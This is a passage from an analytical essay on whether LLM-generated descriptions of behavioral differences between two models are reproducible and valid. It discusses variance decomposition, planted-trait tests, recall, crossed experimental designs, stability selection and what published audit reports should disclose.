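These percentages may not apply to behavioral descriptions, because people's preferences are hard to predict and the lists had up to 30 principles. But a verifier's judgments using "A is more thorough" also depend on what it counts as thorough, and a human reader may understand the word differently.

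### Repeatable scores and changing claims

Pope and colleagues base their claim of high reproducibility on splitting the variation in 1,800 AUCs from three runs into four parts:

AUC = overall average + effect of the altered model + effect of the prompt bank + effect of the run + remainder

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which altered model | 36.6% |
| Which prompt bank | 0.8% |
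| Which run | 0.02% |
| Remainder | 62.6% |

The run effect measures only how far a run's average AUC is above or below the overall average. Suppose one run reports longer answers (AUC 0.70), more tables (0.60) and more jokes (0.56), and another reports more hedging (0.70), more warnings (0.60) and riskier advice (0.56). Their averages are identical, so the run explains none of the variance. But the two descriptions share no claims, and theme churn is 1.

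A figure as low as 0.02% would be unsurprising even if no claim had ever recurred. Each run's average covers 600 hypotheses, which evens out most of the differences among them. If every run drew 600 new AUCs at random from the same pool, the three averages would still differ slightly by chance, and the run would explain about 0.07% of the variance (62.6% × 2/1,800), which is more than the 0.02% measured.

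Any evidence that claims recur would be in the remainder, mixed up with noise and with differences between topics. AUCs alone can't separate these.

The best counterargument is the planted-trait experiment, in which every run produced at least one hypothesis that named the trait. This shows that content can recur when the difference between two models is large. But Pope and colleagues looked for one known claim per model and did not check whether the other claims recurred.

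A describer comparing two models can report something different on each run, and every version can predict well, because two models usually differ in many ways. Good predictions from one run are therefore no evidence that the next run will make the same claims. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) argues that if a model's performance on a benchmark is unstable, the benchmark won't predict behavior even within its own test environment. That makes sense for a benchmark because it measures the same thing each time, whereas a describer may not.

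### Passing without naming the trait

In the planted-trait experiment, about a third of the hypotheses passed the blind test without naming the trait. Their average AUC on their own topics was 0.90, not far below the 0.96 of those that named it.

A stricter threshold would not cleanly separate hypotheses that named the trait from those that missed it. Scores on their own topics had a standard deviation of 0.03 for the first group and 0.06 for the second, so many hypotheses that missed the trait scored as high as a typical one that named it. A threshold of 0.90 would also reject most findings about subtler changes, such as the ten edited facts.

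The instructions for planting a trait suggest how a hypothesis could pass without naming the trait. Pope and colleagues told Gemini to speak "as if these are your own opinions", whereas the unmodified Gemini in the Hinduism example responded that it has no opinions. A hypothesis like "Model 1 speaks as a neutral AI and Model 2 as a person with views" would therefore probably pass for most of the 36 traits. It would be true, but it wouldn't identify which trait was planted, such as Hinduism or support for gun rights.

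AUC is still useful for ranking, and it is not always clear whether a hypothesis names the trait. Two of the researchers judged 60 hypotheses on this question and agreed on 77% of them. The language model that made these judgments in the experiment agreed with one researcher on 83% and with the other on 77%. All three agreed on only 41 of the 60. Some of the hypotheses counted as misses may therefore be close enough for a reader to work out the trait.

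### Several claims in one hypothesis

A hypothesis can also pass because one part of it is right. In Pope and colleagues' study, the hypothesis about how the distilled model handles prompts on narcissism contains at least five claims: the model reasons step by step, defines its terms, recommends concrete actions such as active listening, brings in cultural ideas such as the Chinese Dream, and sometimes leaves a marker from its hidden reasoning in the answer. The AUC was 0.900, but the verifier may have identified many answers from the step-by-step reasoning or the leftover marker alone.

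In that case, the AUC would not be evidence for the claim about the Chinese Dream. But GPT-5's final summary lists Chinese political framing as a separate theme and cites this hypothesis as one of six that support it. The theme could well be true, since the distilled model learned from the outputs of a model made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. But nobody has tested the theme, and a reader who follows the citation and finds an AUC of 0.900 would probably think it had been tested.

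Some validated hypotheses contain details that probably come from just a few of the outputs the describer read. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, one hypothesis was that the original model's answers centered on the video game Guitar Hero and Western musicians, while the altered model's answers shifted to K-pop and celebrity court cases. It passed with an AUC of 0.572, close to the lowest passing score on that prompt bank.

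The autoencoder method that Kempf and colleagues tested produced similar combinations. According to one hypothesis, the Qwen model retrained on risky financial advice uses more pronouns that refer back to earlier subjects and promotes aggressive growth strategies. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 82.4%, but that figure doesn't establish whether the pronouns were more common.

Combining traits helps to detect weak differences. Suppose A and B differ in three unrelated traits, each with an AUC of 0.60. If the verifier's scores follow a bell curve and it gives all three traits equal weight, the combined hypothesis will have an AUC of about 0.67. With 200 judgments, the combined hypothesis would pass the strict threshold of 0.638, while each trait would fail on its own.

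The developer could keep this advantage by testing the combined hypothesis first and then scoring its parts separately, with more judgments for each. The developer should then remove any part that still fails, or at least flag it with a warning. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that combining traits makes their hypotheses better at telling models apart but harder to interpret.

### What accuracy leaves out

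A description can also consist entirely of true statements and leave out the most important one. Two measures from information retrieval, the study of search systems, help to separate these problems:

precision = true claims reported / all claims reported

recall = true claims reported / all true claims

Tests on held-out outputs help estimate precision. Estimating recall also requires the total number of true differences between the models, which nobody knows. Madras and colleagues face this problem when they compare search methods. Statisticians normally measure a test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. But the true patterns in a model's behavior usually can't be listed, so the researchers count how many true patterns each method finds with the same number of queries. This shows which method finds more, but not how many patterns they all miss.

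A highly accurate description can still omit an important behavior. In Kempf and colleagues' study, hypotheses about the retrained Gemma model averaged above 87% accuracy with both methods. One of them, that the model gives shorter and less detailed answers, reached 97.3%. But neither method found the planted habit of assuming the user is female. For the two Gemini versions, average accuracy was only 63.4% with the language-model method and 72.3% with the autoencoder method, although both methods found formatting changes that the team later confirmed by counting. A developer who judged the descriptions by average accuracy would have trusted those of Gemma more.

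The accuracy figures for Gemma were correct, since the habit hardly appeared in its answers to the prompts used. They would mislead only a reader who took high accuracy as a sign that the description was complete.

Repeating the analysis can give a rough idea of how many true differences it misses. Suppose two runs each find five true differences and have two in common. The second run found two of the first run's five, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all true differences, there are about 12 or 13, and the two runs together have found eight. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many animals in a second catch already carry a tag from the first.

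For descriptions, this estimate would probably be too low, because both runs are likely to find the same obvious differences and miss the same rare ones. If both runs report only length and formatting, for example, the estimate will be that nothing is missing, even if there are other differences.

### When prediction is enough

For some purposes, a description only needs to predict outputs, and it doesn't matter whether it identifies the cause or whether other descriptions work equally well. Suppose the developer pays for access to model A and wants to check that the provider hasn't quietly replaced it with B. She could use either "A gives longer answers" or "A hedges more" without knowing which trait explains the other. She also loses nothing if another run would have produced a third description that works just as well.

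Even for this purpose, she should use prompts like those in the original test. D'Amour and colleagues describe an image classifier for skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors drew around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer well in the original images, but they would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor examined the patient. The description "A gives longer answers" could likewise predict well on chat questions and fail on code.

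A description can correctly predict a difference between models without explaining it. The hypotheses about the edited model correctly predicted that it would bring up Albania and the USSR in unrelated answers, but they could not show why. Pope and colleagues suggest that the cause was the content of the ten edits. One edit gave a man's last place of residence as Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another used Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require editing the model again with other places and checking whether it brings up those places in unrelated answers instead.

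Choosing the right repair also depends on having the right explanation. For the edited model, Pope and colleagues propose a different kind of training for each problem: alignment training for its greater willingness to endorse harm, practice in staying on topic for the political tangents, and examples of suitable formats for the quizzes. They do not test these repairs. If a hypothesis is about a trait that only accompanies the real problem, the developer may fix the wrong thing. For example, she might train A to hedge less when a length limit would have been enough. Trying a repair is also a good test of the explanation, because the unwanted behavior should become less common if the explanation is right.

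Prediction is least helpful for showing that a model is safe, because the accuracy of a description's claims is not evidence that the description leaves out nothing dangerous. Pope and colleagues warn that their pipeline examines typical outputs and may miss failures that are rare or appear only when someone tries to provoke them. Kempf and colleagues say the methods they studied need much more testing before anyone uses them as the only check in a rigorous safety audit.

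### Stable descriptions that are false or empty

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) tested how far agreement between runs can be trusted as a sign of accuracy, using a task with a known answer. Three models selected genes from the same table of gene activity statistics according to set rules, ten times for each prompt. Riasat compared their lists with a reference list from standard statistical software. The overlap between two lists is the number of genes on both divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means the lists are identical.

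| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with reference, strict threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Overlap with reference, relaxed threshold | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Overlap with reference, top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Overlap between repeat runs, top 20 borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented gene names per run, ranking task | 0 | 0 | 20 |

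On the borderline genes, all three models were perfectly consistent, but only Gemini was right. GPT-5.2's list of 20 genes had an overlap of 0.14 with the correct list of 20, which means they shared about five genes, so GPT-5.2 chose the same 15 or so wrong genes in every run. In a separate ranking task, Claude listed 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

Gemini's lists depended heavily on the prompt. Riasat asked for the top 20 genes with two similar prompts, one emphasizing statistical significance and the other effect size. The two lists shared only about three genes, an overlap of 0.08. The change in emphasis may justify some of the difference, but repeating either prompt alone would not have revealed the difference.

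The experiment used a single dataset, and a short program could have selected the genes exactly. Claude may also have failed to read the table properly rather than judged poorly. Describing a language model is much more open-ended, and the themes that Bagal and colleagues measured in customer feedback were far less stable than the gene lists. The experiment still shows that a model can make the same mistake in every run, and more runs then make the mistake look more certain without correcting it.

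A description can be stable and predictive without being informative. If a describer wrote "Model 1 speaks as a neutral AI and Model 2 as a person with views" in every run of the planted-trait experiment, theme churn would be 0 and the hypothesis would probably pass the blind test almost every time. The developer would still not know which trait the researchers had planted.

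## How can stability be tested and improved?

Most experiments so far changed one part of the analysis at a time, often on a task other than describing language models. The developer could get a direct answer for A and B by running one experiment with every combination of describer, describer prompt and set of conversations.

### A crossed experiment

Suppose a researcher picks three describer models from different companies, words her request in three equivalent ways, and draws four random samples of conversations from her log. Each sample has 20 conversations on each of ten topics, and the describer writes one single-claim hypothesis per topic. Running each combination three times gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 descriptions. She saves the target models' answers beforehand so that every describer reads the same text.

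In a crossed design, every describer works with every prompt and every sample. If each describer had its own sample, a researcher couldn't tell whether the describer or the sample had caused a difference. The researcher also needs to repeat each combination, because a single run cannot separate chance from the effect of that combination. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs for this reason.

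The developer then pools the 1,080 hypotheses, groups those that make the same claim in the same direction, and counts how many descriptions contain each claim. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Claim | Describer 1 (of 36) | Describer 2 (of 36) | Describer 3 (of 36) | All (of 108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives longer answers | 36 | 35 | 34 | 105 (97%) |
| A adds more warnings | 33 | 18 | 3 | 54 (50%) |
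| A asks more follow-up questions | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 (50%) |
| A recommends riskier investments | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 (25%) |

Mentions of warnings and follow-up questions recur equally often, but only mentions of warnings depend heavily on the describer. If all 27 mentions of risky investments come from the same sample, then every describer reported the behavior on every run when given the right conversations. The low recurrence is then due to the sampling and is no reason to doubt the claim.

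A researcher can measure how much the choice of describer matters by scoring each description 1 if it contains a given claim and 0 if it doesn't. For the claim about warnings, the 108 scores have a variance of 0.25. The three describers' rates (33/36, 18/36 and 3/36) have a variance of 0.116, so the choice of describer accounts for 46% of the variance. If the describers were identical, it would account for about 2% by chance.

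### Dividing the variation by source

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and ratings, does this for all the claims together. It treats a claim's recurrence as a measurement and asks how well that measurement would hold up with other describers, prompts and samples. In a simplified form,

reliability = V_claim / (V_claim + V_d/n_d + V_p/n_p + V_s/n_s + V_c/(n_d n_p n_s) + V_r/(n_d n_p n_s n_r))

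V_claim is the variance between claims in how often they recur overall. V_d, V_p and V_s measure how much each claim's recurrence depends on the describer, prompt and sample. V_c measures the effect of particular combinations of the three, and V_r measures the variation between identical runs. Each n is the number of describers, prompts, samples or runs. If reliability were 1, the claims would rank the same way with a new set of describers, prompts and samples.

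The formula is useful for planning because it predicts the reliability of experiments that nobody has run yet. Suppose the variances are 0.06 for claims, 0.04 for describers, 0.005 for prompts, 0.02 for samples, 0.015 for combinations and 0.08 for runs (again invented):

| Describers | Prompts | Samples | Runs of each | Descriptions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
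| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 108 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 24 | 0.74 |

Twelve descriptions are much more informative when they come from several describers and samples than when they all repeat one combination. With these variances, 24 descriptions from six describers are as good as 108 from three. The developer still has to run the full experiment first, or at least a small version of it, because she can't know the variances without measuring them.

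*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar pattern when language models judged whether answers were safe. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A full design with five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of using one judge and one prompt.

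More data can make a result misleading if one judge scores all of it. Messing had three language models judge matches from Arena with five different prompts, then built 95% confidence intervals from the scores of one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of these intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts, because they had narrowed around that one judge's answer. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores.

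These studies measured scores, but descriptions can also differ in what they mention. Repeated runs with the same setup may therefore vary more for descriptions than for scores, as Bagal and colleagues' results on customer feedback suggest. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from. Two describers, two prompts, two samples and two runs of each combination would give the developer 16 descriptions, enough for a rough idea of this.

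She must also decide how far to generalize. Messing treats the models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately rather than sampling them at random. If she does the same, her results apply to her three describers and may not hold for a fourth.

### The cost

At Pope and colleagues' average cost of about $0.09 per hypothesis, the full experiment's 1,080 hypotheses would cost about $97, and the 16-description pilot would cost about $14. Using all 135 of their personality topics instead of ten would raise the cost of the full experiment to about $1,300.

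These figures are based on GPT-5's prices in that study for every describer ($1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens) and Qwen3-Next's prices for the verifier ($0.10 and $0.80). They are also based on 20 short answers from each target model per hypothesis and 120 to 400 verifier judgments. They exclude the cost of generating the target models' answers, which Pope and colleagues did on their own hardware, but include the cost of the summaries for the diversification instruction, which this experiment doesn't need.

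The verifier accounts for a small part of the total cost. Based on the published token counts, a thousand verifier judgments cost about $0.08, while writing one hypothesis costs $0.04 to $0.05. The developer can therefore afford to test each distinct claim on far more outputs than Pope and colleagues did, especially if she merges duplicates first.

### Keeping the claims that recur

The simplest way to improve stability is to collect many descriptions and keep only the claims that most of them share. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) presents a formal version of this idea for choosing a few relevant variables from a long list. The procedure runs the usual selection method on about 100 random halves of the data and keeps the variables whose share of selections passes a threshold, typically between 60% and 90%.

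They tested it on 4,088 genes that might affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium makes. They scrambled the data for all but six genes, so that any link between a scrambled gene and the vitamin was due to chance. A standard method, tuned for prediction, selected 14 scrambled genes. In the repeated runs, at least four of the six unscrambled genes stood out clearly, and a version with extra randomness ranked all six above every scrambled gene.

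The method also comes with a limit on errors. If each run selects q variables on average from p candidates, and the threshold is π, then

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

With ten selections from 200 candidates and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 100 / (0.8 × 200), or about 0.6 false selections.

The developer can use the procedure but cannot rely on this guarantee. A describer has no fixed list of candidates, so p is unknown. The proof also assumes, in effect, that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains. A describer that tends to call any model verbose would break this assumption and would keep repeating the claim when it is false. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) does not need the assumption, but its limit applies to selections that the underlying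 method would rarely make, whether or not they are false. For descriptions, this would guarantee stability but not truth, so the surviving claims still need a verifier.

A recurrence threshold can also remove true claims about rare behavior. About half of all 20-pair samples would contain none of the harmful advice in Kempf and colleagues' study, so a claim about that advice could not reliably reach a 60% threshold, however good the describer was. The developer should have the verifier test any worrying claim, even one that appeared only once.

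Overlapping claims cause a different problem, vote splitting. If "longer", "more detailed" and "more thorough" each appear in 30% of the descriptions, and never together, all three would fail a 60% threshold even though 90% of the descriptions contain one of them. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) simulated vote splitting with ten near-copies of one important variable. The selection method tended to pick one copy at random each time, so the copies often ranked below variables that mattered much less. They propose counting how often the method selects at least one member of a group of similar variables.

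When a group of similar descriptions recurs, that doesn't show which wording is right. Model A could give longer answers without being more thorough, so the verifier should test each wording separately.

Pooling runs from several describers can preserve a claim that one describer often misses. In the therapy interview that Jain and colleagues analyzed, a theme about Internal Family Systems, a type of psychotherapy, appeared in three of Gemini's six runs, five of GPT-4o's and four of Claude's. A 60% threshold would have excluded the theme if applied to Gemini's runs alone, but the theme met that threshold across all three models, appearing in 12 of 18 runs.

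### Pooling and grouping

The developer can pool many small descriptions instead of comparing complete ones. Kempf and colleagues do this by clustering remarks on individual pairs of answers. One odd remark then has little influence, and the size of a cluster gives a first estimate of how common the behavior its remarks describe is.

After pooling, some of the instability comes from the clustering. Yi and colleagues recommend rerunning parts of such an analysis with different random seeds or resampled data and comparing the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The developer should compare the clusters' members as well as their names, because a model could name the same cluster "caution" in one run and "safety warnings" in the next.

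She can also group finished hypotheses by their scores on the same outputs, as Pope and colleagues do within a single run. They choose the number of groups that best separates the hypotheses, while keeping an average of at least three per group. To represent each group, they pick the hypothesis with the highest AUC from the half of its members that correlate best with the rest. Grouping all 1,080 hypotheses in the crossed experiment by their scores on 200 shared outputs would take 216,000 verifier judgments and cost about $17.

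The limit of eight groups keeps the list short, but it would probably group some unrelated claims together in a pool this large. A group's representative could also change between analyses if two members had nearly equal AUCs. Publishing the whole group alongside its representative would let readers see that little had changed.

### Freezing the wording

Once a describer has found a behavior, the developer can track it without the describer. She can keep the description's exact wording, the verifier and the verifier's instructions fixed, and measure how often the description applies to new outputs. If "A recommends investments without mentioning their risks" applies to 60 of 1,000 answers, the frequency is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 7.5%. She can repeat the measurement on each new version of the model for about $0.08 each time.

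If an evaluator freezes a list of claims about a model's behavior and measures how often each one holds, a change in frequency can't come from a describer rewording a claim or leaving it out. It could still come from a different prompt bank or an unannounced update to the verifier that scores the answers. To check for an update, the evaluator can keep a few hundred old answers and have the verifier rescore them with each new measurement. Freezing the claims also limits the evaluator to behaviors she already knows about.

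### A fixed taxonomy

Bagal and colleagues tested a more complete version of this idea on customer feedback. A separate step first assigned each record to themes and subthemes in a stored taxonomy. When a user asked for the top complaints, the agent looked up the stored themes and counts instead of grouping the records from scratch.

The comparison ran all three designs on the same 1,000 records with Claude Opus 4.8. Volume disagreement is the average relative difference in the number of records attached to a matched theme.

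| Design | Valid answers (of 30) | Theme churn | Volume disagreement | Cost of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that reads everything | 30 | 0.765 | 0.244 | $21.82 |
| Split into ten batches, then merge | 28 | 0.841 | 0.247 | $37.30 |
| Fixed taxonomy | 28 | 0.104 | 0.000 | $16.54 |

With the taxonomy, churn was 0.000 for reasons for feedback, 0.185 for pain points and 0.126 for feature requests. Whenever a theme appeared in two runs, its count was the same in both.

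Only part of the improvement comes from wording, which barely changes when a label is stored, making the label easy to match. In an earlier comparison on 1,000 records, where the two designs used different models, loosening the matching threshold to 0.76 lowered churn only to 0.439 for Claude Fable 5 without a taxonomy. The taxonomy agent's churn was 0.148 at every threshold.

The counts were identical because the agent read them from stored assignments. They show that the lookup is repeatable, but not that the records are in the right categories or would be assigned to the same ones again. With the taxonomy, the agent's example records for a matched theme also changed about as much between runs as they did without it (0.461 against 0.448, where 0 means identical examples).

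Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back at that earlier stage, but they did not measure this. The developer could test it by building the taxonomy several times, from different samples and with different describers, and computing the churn between the versions. The costs they report leave out building the taxonomy and assigning the records. They also do not claim that the stable answers are more accurate.

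A taxonomy for behavioral descriptions might contain categories such as length, refusals, factual errors and risky advice. It would make successive versions of a model easy to compare but would give up much of what makes describers useful. For example, one of the side effects that Pope and colleagues found was recasting entertainers as Albanian politicians. Hardly anyone would have thought to include a category for this, and with a fixed list it might have been classed as a factual error and attracted no attention.

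As a compromise, the developer can use the taxonomy for known behaviors and keep running an open-ended describer on fresh samples. Yi and colleagues suggest reporting a novelty rate, the share of a model's themes that have no counterpart in a human list. The developer could calculate the same rate against her taxonomy. If the rate rises after an update, the model may have started doing something that her categories don't cover. She can then add a category and apply it to the old outputs too, which keeps the comparison over time fair.

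### What a published description should report

Readers can't judge how stable a description is from its claims alone. A report on the crossed experiment could give them the following details, here with invented figures for the claim about warnings:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Describers and verifier | Exact versions, settings and dates of use |
| Describer prompts | Full text of all three wordings |
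| Prompt bank | Where the users' questions came from and how the developer selected them |
| Sample | Four random samples of 200 conversations, with one answer per model |
| Runs | 108 complete, plus 5 with answers in the wrong format |
| Recurrence | 54 of 108 descriptions (33, 18 and 3 of 36 by describer) |
| Frequency | 22% of 800 held-out prompts (95% interval 19–25%) |
| Accuracy | 81% of the 176 cases where the claim applies (75–87%) |
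| Rejected hypotheses | 62 of 140 distinct claims, each with its test result |

Recurrence should be broken down by describer, since "54 of 108" alone would not show that one describer almost never mentioned warnings. The intervals for frequency and accuracy account only for uncertainty from sampling the prompts. In two of Messing's applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53% to 70% too small. Repeating the measurement with a second verifier would give readers some idea of how much uncertainty the intervals leave out.

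Readers need to see the rejected hypotheses because the more hypotheses a developer tests, the stronger the evidence for each claim must be. Madras and colleagues account for this with false discovery corrections. Five claims that passed out of six tested are more convincing than five out of 200. The rejected hypotheses also show what the describers looked for and didn't find, although some may have failed only because the test was too small.

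The reported number of runs should include any the developer decided not to use. Otherwise, a company could generate dozens of descriptions of its model and publish only the most flattering one. Benchmarks already have this problem. Messing cites a study that found 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Arena before its launch, but only the top scorer's result was published. In a simulation of this practice with a single language-model judge and prompt, picking the best of 27 added 56 points to a model's Arena rating. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the gain to 32 points.
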